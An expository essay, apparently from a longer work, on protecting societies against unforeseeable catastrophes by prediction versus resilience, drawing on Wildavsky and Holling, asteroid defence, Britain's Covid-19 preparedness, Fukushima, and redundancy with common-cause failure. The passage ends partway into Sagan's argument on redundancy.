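# Resilience and Prediction as Defences against Unforeseeable Catastrophes

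## Anticipating disasters and withstanding them

A society can protect itself against disaster in two broad ways. It can predict specific dangers and block each one, as with a levee against a river or a vaccine against a virus. Or it can build up resources that help in almost any emergency, such as stored food, spare capacity, savings and people who know how to organise. Most countries do some of both. Scholars of public policy, ecology and engineering have argued about the right balance since at least the 1970s. The argument is hardest to settle for kinds of catastrophe that nobody foresaw, because planners have no specific danger to block and have to build general protection without knowing what it must withstand.

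### Anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He described anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind" that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage (quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, Hidden Cove's essay on the book). An example is a rule that keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown it to be safe. He defined resilience as "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest", which includes learning to bounce back. Healthcare researchers still cite that definition, for example in *Defining the boundaries and operational concepts of resilience*.

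Anticipation requires a good deal of knowledge. According to *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, planners must know what harm to expect, how probable it is, and that a remedy exists which will not make matters worse. Resilience requires far less foresight but far more general resources, among which the article names organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication. Aaron Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, though he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

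Wildavsky also linked resilience with decentralised trial and error and anticipation with slow, central regulation, according to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990), a review essay on his book and several others. But either strategy can be central or decentralised. A central government can store grain for no particular emergency, and a single householder can bolt a bookcase to the wall against earthquakes. Defined without reference to government, anticipation means identifying a specific hazard in advance and building a countermeasure to it. Resilience is the capacity to survive a shock, keep essential functions going and recover, whatever the cause.

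*A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023), a review of the vocabulary that researchers apply to power grids and other critical infrastructure, distinguishes protection, which addresses a system's weakness against specific events, from resilience, which addresses its ability to cope with any event. Many measures provide both. For example, an engineer who widens a safety margin against unspecified trouble also protects the system against some familiar trouble, such as extreme weather. A workable test for classifying a measure is whether the builder had to name the hazard to choose the measure.

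### Return and persistence

"Bouncing back" can mean two different things, which the ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished fifteen years before Wildavsky's book. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), Holling defined "stability" as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable if it returns faster and fluctuates less. He defined "resilience" as the ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships between populations. Other ecologists continued to use "resilience" for quick return as well, and in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996) Holling gave each sense its own name. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance and speed of return. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before becoming a different kind of system.

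He illustrated the difference with a ball on a landscape. If the landscape is a single bowl, the only things worth measuring are how hard it is to push the ball off the bottom and how quickly it rolls back. If there are several hollows, the size of the push needed to send the ball over a ridge into the next one matters more. The ridge can also wear down over the years, so that smaller pushes are enough, and an observer who watches only the ball will not notice the change.

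Holling called the forests of eastern Canada highly unstable and, for that very reason, enormously resilient. The spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on balsam fir, had broken out there six times since the early 1700s and was very rare in between. An outbreak needs mature fir and a run of unusually dry years. It kills most of the fir but spares much of the spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out. Young fir then grows up again underneath. These violent swings in insect numbers allow the whole community of trees and insects to persist.

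Wild herds once grazed the semiarid grasslands of east and south Africa in short, intense bursts, which periodically gave deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses an advantage over more productive grasses that die in drought. Ranchers replaced this pattern with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. Output rose, but the productive grasses took over, and a drought that the grassland would once have withstood could now turn it into woody scrub.

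For disasters on the largest scale, persistence is more important than engineering resilience. A city whose engineers restore power within a day of every storm has high engineering resilience, but its people might not survive a year without electricity. Persistence also does not require a return to the old state. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010) point out in *The Rise of Resilience* that a strict return to the status quo is impossible after a disaster, because a new status quo always follows. They suggest that resuming key functions rapidly would be impressive enough after a catastrophic event.

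Holling thought that managers could build for persistence without predicting the future precisely, as long as they could design systems able to absorb events in whatever unexpected form they took. This claim is a large part of resilience's appeal as a defence against unforeseen disasters. But he also wrote that calculating how much disturbance a real ecosystem can take requires an immense amount of knowledge that will seldom be available. A society may therefore be able to increase its resilience without foresight and still have little idea how resilient it is.

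### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers distinguish between hazard, exposure and vulnerability because a violent event does not cause damage by itself. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference guide, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may kill people, destroy property or disrupt society. Exposure is the presence of people, housing and other assets in places where the hazard can strike. Vulnerability is the set of characteristics that make those people and assets susceptible to harm.

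On 12 January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake hit Haiti, and on 27 February one of magnitude 8.8 hit Chile. Each step of magnitude corresponds to roughly 32 times as much energy, so the Chilean earthquake was about 500 times as energetic. Yet Lovett, in *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*, reported an estimated 230,000 dead in Haiti and a first count of 708 in Chile. Both numbers are uncertain, and a year later Haiti's prime minister put his country's toll at 316,000, according to the Center for Global Development. On any of these figures, the smaller earthquake killed hundreds of times as many people.

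Exposure partly explains why Chile's larger earthquake was less destructive than Haiti's. Seismologists interviewed in EARTH Magazine's *Chile's quake larger but less destructive than Haiti's* explained that the Haitian earthquake struck 25 kilometres from the capital, Port-au-Prince, at a depth of 13 kilometres, whereas the Chilean one was deeper and farther from populated areas. They also pointed to differences in vulnerability, since Chile had stricter building codes and its modern buildings could resist shaking. Florida International University's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath* gives more weight to vulnerability than to exposure.

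Chile's low vulnerability came from anticipation. The country has a long history of large earthquakes, and its building codes were written for that known hazard. About half of its casualties in 2010 came from a different hazard, the tsunami that followed the shaking. When nobody can identify the hazard in advance, planners can still reduce exposure and vulnerability, but only by general means, such as spreading people and supplies over many places or making poor communities richer.

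Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, carry the same scheme over to threats against humanity as a whole. They write risk as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The risk of a catastrophe can be treated as the product of the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. Nobody can put numbers into this formula, but it shows that reducing any one factor reduces the risk. Some researchers complain that work on the worst risks has concentrated on spectacular hazards, when a modest shock can bring down a society that is already fragile. They make an exception for a few hazards so extreme that exposure and vulnerability hardly matter. If a physics experiment made the Earth's neighbourhood unfit for life, everyone would be exposed and nobody could withstand it, so the only defence would be to stop the experiment.

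### Catastrophe and extinction

That exception marks the difference between extinction and a global catastrophe, which seriously damages human well-being across the world but leaves survivors. If a disaster killed 99 per cent of eight billion people, the remaining 80 million, about as many as live in Germany, might rebuild. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader term "existential risk", which Liu and colleagues take as their starting point, covers extinction and any other event that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential.

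People can recover and learn from error only if some of them survive. Wildavsky had conceded this ten years before his book. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover if their environment were so precarious that the slightest error could spread into catastrophe. Resilience can still help prevent extinction by keeping a global catastrophe from killing everyone.

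### A ladder of foreseeability

How far people can anticipate a disaster depends on what they know beforehand. This knowledge can be divided into four levels, with the planner knowing less at each successive level.

At the lowest level of uncertainty, people know both the kind of danger and its odds. The economist Frank Knight, whose 1921 work Short summarises, reserved the word "risk" for such contingencies, which a business can insure against because their odds can be calculated. Road deaths in the United States are an example. Wildavsky and Wildavsky give a rate of 15 per 100,000 people a year in the early 2000s, or about 43,000 deaths in a population of about 290 million. No one could say who would die, but an insurer could set a premium and a highway department could work out what a guard rail was worth.

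At the next level, people know the kind of danger but not its odds. Knight called this uncertainty, and many later writers use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot defend any probabilities for them. American regulators faced it when they tried to set limits for industrial chemicals that might cause cancer. Laboratories gave rodents enormous doses, and analysts then used a mathematical model to estimate the risk from the tiny doses that people receive. Wildavsky and Wildavsky object that many models fit the data, that their risk estimates differ by a factor of thousands, and that science offers no way to choose among them unless researchers know how the chemical causes cancer. One model might put a chemical exactly at the Environmental Protection Agency's threshold of one extra death per million people exposed over a lifetime, while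 another might put it at one death in several billion. The Wildavskys conclude that such estimates have no validity whatsoever. That verdict is harsh, but even someone who defends the models could not claim to know the odds.

In a harder case, planners know the kind of event but badly misjudge its size. Judith Rodin, who headed the Rockefeller Foundation when Superstorm Sandy hit New York in 2012, recalls in *The Resilience Dividend* that the damage was greater than she and her colleagues had imagined, even though the foundation had helped pay for a report by the city's own climate panel on what hurricanes, flooding and storm surge could do to the city's infrastructure. This case is treacherous because planners usually believe the danger is more predictable than it is. They have identified and studied it, and may have built a wall that is too low.

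Even planners who allow for a much bigger event tend to imagine a bigger version of the last one. *Government Actions and Their Relation to Resilience in Healthcare* found this pattern in official media releases from New South Wales and Ontario early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The two governments prepared for more patients, more of them critically ill, and more demand on hospitals, but the study found little sign that officials were imagining new types of problems.

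The least foreseeable dangers are of a kind that nobody has conceived. Holling's 1973 paper describes a small, clear case in a crater lake in Italy. Plant and animal growth in the lake had stayed at the same low level since soon after the last glacial period, while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Around 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia, a road that slightly altered the flow of water into the lake. The lake quickly became nutrient-rich and overgrown, a change that ecologists now call eutrophication. The builders could not have judged this outcome improbable, because they had no concept of it. Decision theorists call this condition unawareness, and *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) is one recent attempt to formalise choice under it.

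In *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, a study of how mobile networks might cope with the unexpected, Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025) observe that a surprise that keeps happening soon becomes something engineers can expect and design for. The events that remain unforeseeable therefore tend to be rare and poorly documented. The researchers doubt that a resilience strategy based mainly on a list of possible threats can succeed, because the events that matter most are missing from the list.

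How foreseeable a danger is depends on who is assessing it. Boin and colleagues define resilience in terms of disturbances that the people inside a system perceive as outside the normal and expected range. They class the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 as a surprise, and it was one for the people on the beaches, although seismologists had long known that undersea earthquakes can cause such waves. Dangers also become more foreseeable as knowledge grows. Short argues against Wildavsky that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientific study has only recently discovered. A catastrophe is therefore unforeseeable to particular people, who had not conceived of that kind of disaster or could not model it well enough to prepare for it specifically.

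A protective superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans and charged with protecting them, could presumably make many dangers more predictable, but some might remain unpredictable even to it. It would have to decide how to divide its effort between prediction, resilience, and detecting and responding to threats that nobody has identified. This assumes that the system is aligned, meaning that it pursues human interests, although Liu and colleagues note that research on superintelligence has mostly treated a failure of alignment as the central danger.

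## What a defence built on prediction needs in order to work

To block a disaster in advance, people must conceive of the hazard, model it well enough to estimate its possible size and effects, receive a warning, have a countermeasure that works, and act in time. The Wildavskys' conditions for anticipation cover the harm, its probability and the remedy. Warning and timing matter just as much, since a vaccine can't protect people from an epidemic that has already passed.

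### A chain of five links

Each step depends on the ones before it. Nobody models a hazard that they have not conceived of, and few governments pay for a countermeasure to one that their models show to be minor. The chance that the defence works is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(conceive) × P(model) × P(warning) × P(countermeasure) × P(act in time)

Each factor after the first is the chance of completing that step given that all the earlier ones succeeded. If every step has a 90 per cent chance, the defence as a whole has a 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, chance of working. If the chance of a good model falls to 30 per cent while the others stay at 90, the total drops to about 20 per cent. Perfecting the countermeasure would then add only about two percentage points, whereas doubling the chance of a good model would double the total. If nobody has conceived of the hazard, the first factor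 is zero, and so is the product.

Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real catastrophe. The formula also assumes that each step either succeeds completely or fails completely, but in practice a wall that is a metre too low still stops smaller floods. The formula is most useful for working out which step is most likely to fail, or which one failed.

### Finding and deflecting asteroids

Asteroid defence is the closest thing to a complete working example. Asteroids exploded over Russia in 1908 and 2013, so we know the hazard is real. An asteroid's path depends almost entirely on gravity, and astronomers can often calculate it many decades ahead. Weather, by contrast, is chaotic, so tiny measurement errors soon grow large enough to ruin a forecast. Astronomers can also estimate how many asteroids they have missed, because a survey that keeps finding objects already in the catalogue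 probably has few left to discover. As of 2025, NASA estimated that surveys had found more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which could cause a global catastrophe. It estimated that they had found fewer than half of those at least 140 metres wide, which could devastate a region.

Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, describe the most serious asteroid alert in two decades. A survey telescope in Chile recorded the asteroid on 27 December 2024, and astronomers announced it 12 hours later, after observers in three other countries had also seen it. Monitoring centres then calculated that the asteroid, which was about 60 metres wide, might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, estimate that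 a collision with the Moon would release energy equal to about 6.5 million tonnes of TNT, several hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A collision with the Earth would have released a similar amount.

Late in January 2025 the odds of an impact passed 1 per cent and the asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which ranks impact threats from 0 to 10. The odds peaked at 3.2 per cent, according to *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025). Such a rise is common and often comes before an all-clear. Each observation narrows the range of paths the asteroid might take, and the Earth fills a larger share of that range for as long as it stays inside. A full moon then stopped observations for about a week, after which the asteroid was so faint that only large telescopes could follow it. Their measurements in the second half of February ruled out an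 impact.

According to *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper about a search for the asteroid in old sky images, the asteroid was so faint that there was no practical chance of observing it again until 2028, which would have been too late to prepare a mission to deflect it. But de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) observed it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, they report that it will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre and cannot hit the Earth in the next 100 years. They expect new surveys to discover far more small asteroids, many of which will fade before anyone can determine their orbits precisely. The weak point in warning may then be follow-up observation rather than discovery.

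NASA had already tested a countermeasure. On 26 September 2022 its 580-kilogram DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that circles a larger one called Didymos, at 6.1 kilometres per second. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. One orbit had taken about 11 hours and 55 minutes, according to Greenwood (2026), in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission*. The collision shortened it by roughly 33 minutes, or nearly 5 per cent, which was more than models had predicted, according to Astronomy Now's *NASA's spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA's Hera reveals* (2026). In November 2026 the European Space Agency's Hera probe sent back pictures of a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos and hundreds of boulders drifting around the pair. Debris thrown backwards adds to the push on an asteroid, so the size of the deflection depends on what the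 asteroid is made of, which engineers facing a real threat might not know.

A defence built on prediction also needs time. For example, if a spacecraft changed an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second, a simple straight-line calculation puts the asteroid about 315 kilometres off its old course after a year and 6,300 kilometres off, about the radius of the Earth, after 20 years.

Nobody has yet run the whole chain against a real threat. The response to 2024 YR4 tested detection and warning, and DART tested deflection on a target that NASA had chosen years earlier. American planetary scientists had recognised the gap between warning and deflection in their 2022 survey of research priorities, where they ranked a rapid flyby of an asteroid 50 to 100 metres wide as the most important next demonstration for planetary defence.

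### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

In *Module 1 report*, her first as chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad had thought the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic.

British officials had considered the possibility of new infectious diseases. From at least 2014, their national risk assessments included one scenario for pandemic influenza and another for an "emerging infectious disease". In the 2019 edition, officials assumed 820,000 deaths in the influenza scenario and 200 in the other. The Department of Health and Social Care had based the smaller scenario on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide before health workers contained it. The department's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had called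 an outbreak of that kind likely but warned that it could not say more about likelihood or impact. Officials still treated SARS as representative, so they had no scenario for a new disease, other than influenza, that spread across the world. Covid-19 was such a disease, and by June 2023 it had contributed to more than 225,000 deaths in the UK.

The modelling failed first, and the countermeasures failed as a result. The health service routinely tested patients, traced their contacts and isolated them in small outbreaks of dangerous diseases. Nobody had planned to do this for a whole country, because in the official scenarios no disease that required contact tracing ever became a pandemic. Several editions of the risk assessment stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

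The countermeasure to influenza was weak as well. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5 per cent of those would die. For the 67 million people living in the UK in 2020, that comes to up to 837,500 deaths. The strategy assumed that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, so it planned for coping with the deaths instead of preventing them. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this assumption did more harm than planning for the wrong virus. Hancock had an interest in blaming a strategy he had inherited, but Hallett also found that it did not properly consider prevention. Ministers virtually abandoned the strategy when the pandemic came.

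Some departments and witnesses defended the planners by calling Covid-19 a "black swan", a catastrophe beyond reasonable expectation. Hallett rejected this, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that coronaviruses could cause deadly outbreaks. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that compiled the risk assessments, made the better argument that it was unreasonable to plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. Influenza was also the largest predictable threat from any pathogen, and still is. But a single scenario was a poor basis for planning even for influenza, because the death tolls of its pandemics vary so widely, from about 228,000 in the UK in 1918–20 to 457, by the official count, in 2009–10.

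### The tsunami at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood on a coast known to have tsunamis. When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed the plant in the 1960s, it assumed a maximum tsunami height of 3.1 metres, which waves from the 1960 Chilean earthquake had reached nearby. Later reviews raised this estimate to about 6 metres. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of roughly 14 to 15 metres swept over the site, most of which lay 10 metres above the sea. It flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment that ran the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

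The first failure was again in the modelling link, because the company had anticipated a tsunami but underestimated its size. But in 2008, three years before the disaster, TEPCO's own engineers applied a government panel's assessment of earthquakes off the Pacific coast and calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers then failed to act in time, because they doubted the assessment, asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method, and built no higher defences in the meantime.

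It is disputed whether action would have saved the plant. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court reasoned that a sea wall designed to the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept the water out, because the real earthquake was much larger and the tsunami came from a different direction. A dissenting judge argued that the company could also have made the rooms housing the power equipment watertight. That cheaper measure would have depended less on predicting the wave accurately.

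### Forests tuned to expected fires

Preventing familiar accidents changes the kind of accident that remains. In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, an essay on industrial safety, Epstein recalls learning this in 1991 while analysing the software of the space shuttle's main engines. His colleague Herb Hecht had noticed that in well-tested software, rarely used code fails more often than code that runs every day, and its failures are more severe. Testers have already removed the common faults. Epstein believes the same is true of nuclear plants and chemical facilities, so an accident at a very well-run site is likely to be one for which the staff have no procedure. The essay offers little data for extending the claim beyond software, but the reasoning is plausible.

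Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, go further. In work from the late 1990s they argue that tuning a system to expected shocks can itself make the system fragile to unexpected ones. Their main example is an imaginary forest on a square grid. Each cell is either empty or holds one tree. A spark lands on one cell, and if there is a tree there, the fire burns every tree joined to it through neighbouring cells. The owner wants the highest yield, meaning the trees left after the fire:

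Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

Here ρ is the share of cells with trees and ⟨f⟩ is the average share of cells that burn. An owner who plants at random does well only up to a critical density, about 59 per cent of cells on a large grid. Above that density, separate clumps of trees merge into one mass that spans the forest, and a single spark can burn most of it.

An owner who knows where sparks usually land can do much better by leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks. On a grid of 32 by 32 cells, Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, always in the cell that most improved the expected yield, and reached yields above 90 per cent. The best layouts had most of their firebreaks where sparks were common. Most fires were therefore small, but a spark in the areas where sparks were rare and firebreaks were few burned a very large stand.

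Suppose a smaller forest has two halves of 60 trees each, 95 per cent of sparks land in the western half, and the owner can afford four firebreaks. Putting all four in the west creates five stands of 12 trees there and leaves the east as one stand of 60. The average loss with this tuned layout is 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 60 = 14.4 trees. Two firebreaks in each half would make every stand 20 trees, so the loss would always be 20. The tuned layout is better while the forecast holds. If the climate changes and 95 per cent of sparks land in the east, it loses 57.6 trees on average, while the even layout still loses 20. The owner should choose the tuned layout only if the chance of such a reversal is below about 13 per cent.

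Carlson and Doyle found the same sensitivity in their larger model. When sparks fell evenly across a forest tuned to a different pattern, large fires became more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak could also let a fire through. A randomly planted forest has neither weakness, though it yields far less. They stress that the model is not meant to represent real forests, and that a designer can protect against further uncertainties by accepting a lower yield. Designers who rely on prediction can therefore avoid this fragility if they don't devote all their resources to the shocks they expect.

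Matthiesen and colleagues proved a related result for machine-learning systems that minimise their average loss. As the probability of an event approaches zero, its contribution to the average does too, so the system gains almost nothing by preparing for it. The proof does not justify ignoring catastrophes, because a rare event can still matter if the loss is large enough. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

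### When prediction is the better investment

Despite these failures, prediction has a large advantage over resilience when every link holds, because the disaster never happens. Recovery starts only after the loss, and some losses, such as deaths, are permanent. A targeted measure is also often cheaper. The World Health Organization's intensified campaign against smallpox, which began in 1967, cost roughly 300 million dollars and ended a disease that was killing about two million people a year. Spare hospital beds could not have ended it. DART cost about 325 million dollars, which is small compared with the value of a city, and no ordinary city could withstand a direct hit from an asteroid like 2024 YR4. Hallett cites an estimate that the British government spent more than £376 billion as a result of Covid-19, enough to have funded a great deal of contact tracing.

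These comparisons make prediction look somewhat better than it is, because they involve hazards that people had already identified. A government that bought a separate countermeasure for every hazard on a long list would soon run into Hammond's problem of limited capacity, and it would never use most of the countermeasures.

Planners can also strengthen the first link through horizon scanning, a systematic search for signs of new hazards before they cause harm. Discoveries in basic science sometimes have the same effect. In 1980, when few scientists took the danger of asteroid impacts seriously, the physicist Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that one had caused the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of the kilometre-wide asteroids near the Earth, which it has since met.

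Infectious disease is harder to catalogue. Hallett reports an estimate that mammals and birds carry more than 1.5 million undescribed viruses, about half of which might be able to infect people. Scanners cannot model each one, but they can work out which traits would make a virus dangerous, such as easy transmission and spread before symptoms appear. The World Health Organization also lists "Disease X", a pathogen not yet known to infect humans, among its priority diseases. This entry gives planners a reason to build surveillance that does not depend on knowing the pathogen, but not enough information to decide which vaccine to make.

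More scanning also produces more false alarms, and Hallett warns that too many of them make people lose trust in warnings. David Alexander and Bruce Mann, two specialists in emergency planning, told the inquiry that most civil emergencies are foreseeable in some form. Oliver Letwin, a former minister for government policy, thought that no amount of scanning would ensure an effective response every time. These views are compatible, since a government could foresee most emergencies and still be unprepared for its worst one.

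## Redundancy, diversity and safety margins

Engineers have long protected machines and buildings against failures whose causes they cannot identify in advance. They keep the load on a structure below what it could bear, and they install backups that differ from one another. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Karim Jebari (2014) proposed using the same tools against human extinction. He notes that complex systems usually fail through unforeseen circumstances, imperfect theory, heavier loads than the designer expected, or human error, and that an unforeseen extinction event could arise in the same ways. For example, an attempt to cool the climate might end in disaster because scientists had misunderstood the climate. Safety margins and varied backups reduce performance somewhat, but they also mean that less depends on the designer's assumptions being right. The owner of Carlson and Doyle's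 imaginary forest could make the same trade by spreading the firebreaks evenly.

### Margins and barriers

A safety factor is the largest load a structure can bear without a particular kind of failure, divided by the load that engineers permit. If a bridge can carry 100 tons and the authorities limit traffic to 50, the safety factor is 2. The margin works equally well against corroded steel, a calculation error or an overloaded lorry, and nobody has to predict which will occur. But it protects only against the kind of load used to calculate it. A stricter weight limit would not have prevented the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in March 2024, when the main spans fell within seconds of a container ship hitting a support.

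Jebari treats the number of people in the world, and their spread over most of its land, as a safety factor for the species. He gives 80 as a rough minimum for repopulating the Earth, which would give the present population of eight billion a safety factor of about 100 million. That figure is too high because it doesn't account for how the deaths are related. A disaster that removed the oxygen from the air, for example, would kill everyone regardless of the size of the population.

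A safety barrier is a physical or institutional obstacle that prevents a failure or limits the damage. Jebari sets three conditions for a series of barriers. Each barrier should be sufficient alone, the failure of one should not cause another to fail, and they should differ as much as possible, so that whatever breaches one does not automatically breach the next. Medieval fortresses, for example, had a moat, high walls and soldiers with boiling oil, and some had a secret passage through which the nobility could escape if everything else failed. Lifeboats similarly let people escape when a ship sinks. Jebari proposes a set of permanently inhabited underground shelters to protect humanity.

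Jebari also values diversity for its own sake. Farmers prefer animals that grow fast and produce tender meat, so their herds become more alike, and a single unknown pathogen could kill a large proportion of the animals. Someone worried about pandemics might try to preserve a variety of human immune systems, but he warns that focusing on one threat could leave people exposed to others if they became more alike in other ways. Nobody knows in advance which differences will matter, which is a good reason not to discard diversity carelessly but gives planners little help in deciding how much to pay for. Jebari accepts that diversity can be costly and its benefits obscure.

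### The arithmetic of backups

Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out its value for computers in 1956, when engineers were building them from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) reports that he proposed sending the same information through several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave, which could make the whole system more reliable than any of its parts.

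Suppose a hospital has three backup generators, each of which fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that one generator failing doesn't make another more likely to fail, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). Each extra generator makes a total failure ten times rarer. Regulators rely heavily on this calculation. Downer reports that the American aviation authority requires safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years. No laboratory can test a part for that long, but engineers can calculate such a low rate by multiplying the failure rates of two or three ordinary parts.

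Now suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as dirty fuel in a shared tank. Each generator still fails 10 per cent of the time, but 9 points of this come from its own faults and 1 point from the shared cause. The chance that all three fail is about 0.09³ + 0.01 = 0.0107, or 1.1 per cent, roughly eleven times the earlier figure. For n backups the general formula is

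P(all fail) ≈ [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ + βQ

In the beta-factor model, which engineers use to describe backups that can fail together, Q is the failure rate of one backup and β is the share of its failures that have a common cause. Adding backups shrinks the rate at which they all fail independently towards zero, but it does not change βQ, the rate at which a common cause disables them all.

| Number of backups | No shared cause | A tenth of failures shared | A twentieth shared |
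|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

A hospital with three generators gains almost nothing from a fourth of the same kind, because most of the remaining risk comes from causes that would disable all of them. Removing half of those shared causes, for instance by giving one generator its own fuel, would nearly halve the risk. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, says that common-cause failures are typically a tenth of all failures and also concludes that adding more than two or three identical units helps little. He recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, separating units physically, and avoiding shared controls, power or locations.

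The beta-factor model is crude because it includes only shared events that disable every backup. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, prefers an "alpha-factor" model, in which analysts use failure records to estimate how often one event disables exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. For three backups, the alpha-factor model adds the case in which a shared event disables two and the third fails independently.

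A more serious problem is that the estimates come from ordinary breakdowns. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that common-cause events at American nuclear plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Engineers have evidently become good at removing the shared causes they know about, but they now have fewer events for estimating what remains. In the same records, failures with environmental causes, such as fire, debris or extreme temperature, were two to three times as likely to be shared as failures in general.

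An unforeseen catastrophe would probably affect most backups through their surroundings, so β, the share of failures with a common cause, could be far above a tenth. If it were half, all three generators would still fail together 5 per cent of the time, and the two extra generators would only halve the hospital's risk.

### How backups come to share a weakness

On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean. The aircraft could fly on one engine, and the industry considered the loss of all four so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. Volcanic ash had clogged the engines. They restarted after the aircraft glided out of the ash cloud, and it landed safely in Jakarta. Downer says that nobody had considered ash. The engines were independent with respect to every cause of failure that engineers had thought of,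 but ash affected all four at once.

Backups can also fail together if they share a location, a design or maintenance staff. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and its fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, which the crew needed to steer. The systems had separate pumps and differently designed power sources, but all three ran close enough to the engine for the fragments to hit them. At Fukushima, the same flood disabled multiple backup generators. In 1996 the guidance computer of Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket shut down because a number was too large for it to process. Control passed to an identical computer, which had already shut down for the same reason. During checks on one Lockheed L-1011, maintenance staff left the same oil seals off all three engines.

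The usual remedy is to build the backups differently. Experiments that Downer cites confirm that this increases safety, though by less than full independence would. Separate teams tend to produce similar designs if they have similar training and receive the same specification. They also share assumptions about what conditions are normal. If every team designs its engine to survive birds of up to four pounds, a twenty-pound swan threatens all the engines, however different they are inside. Different machines may also contain the same part. According to the NRC, a pump driven by a motor and another driven by a steam turbine both failed at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee in 1998 because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft.

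Diversity also requires some foresight, because two machines can differ in many ways, from wire colour to power source, and someone has to decide which differences are worth paying for. A useful rule is to vary the physical principle rather than the details. Aircraft can measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, and few events disrupt all three.

A whole society can be vulnerable to a fault in one product. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in many countries. Thousands of organisations had separately chosen the same well-regarded product. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, cite the outages as evidence that faults now spread between critical systems in complicated ways. They add that flexibility also has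 a drawback, since a system with more interacting parts may break down more often.

### When another backup makes things worse

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra backup can be harmful, whereas under the beta-factor model it is at worst useless. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when officials and experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints much of his reasoning.

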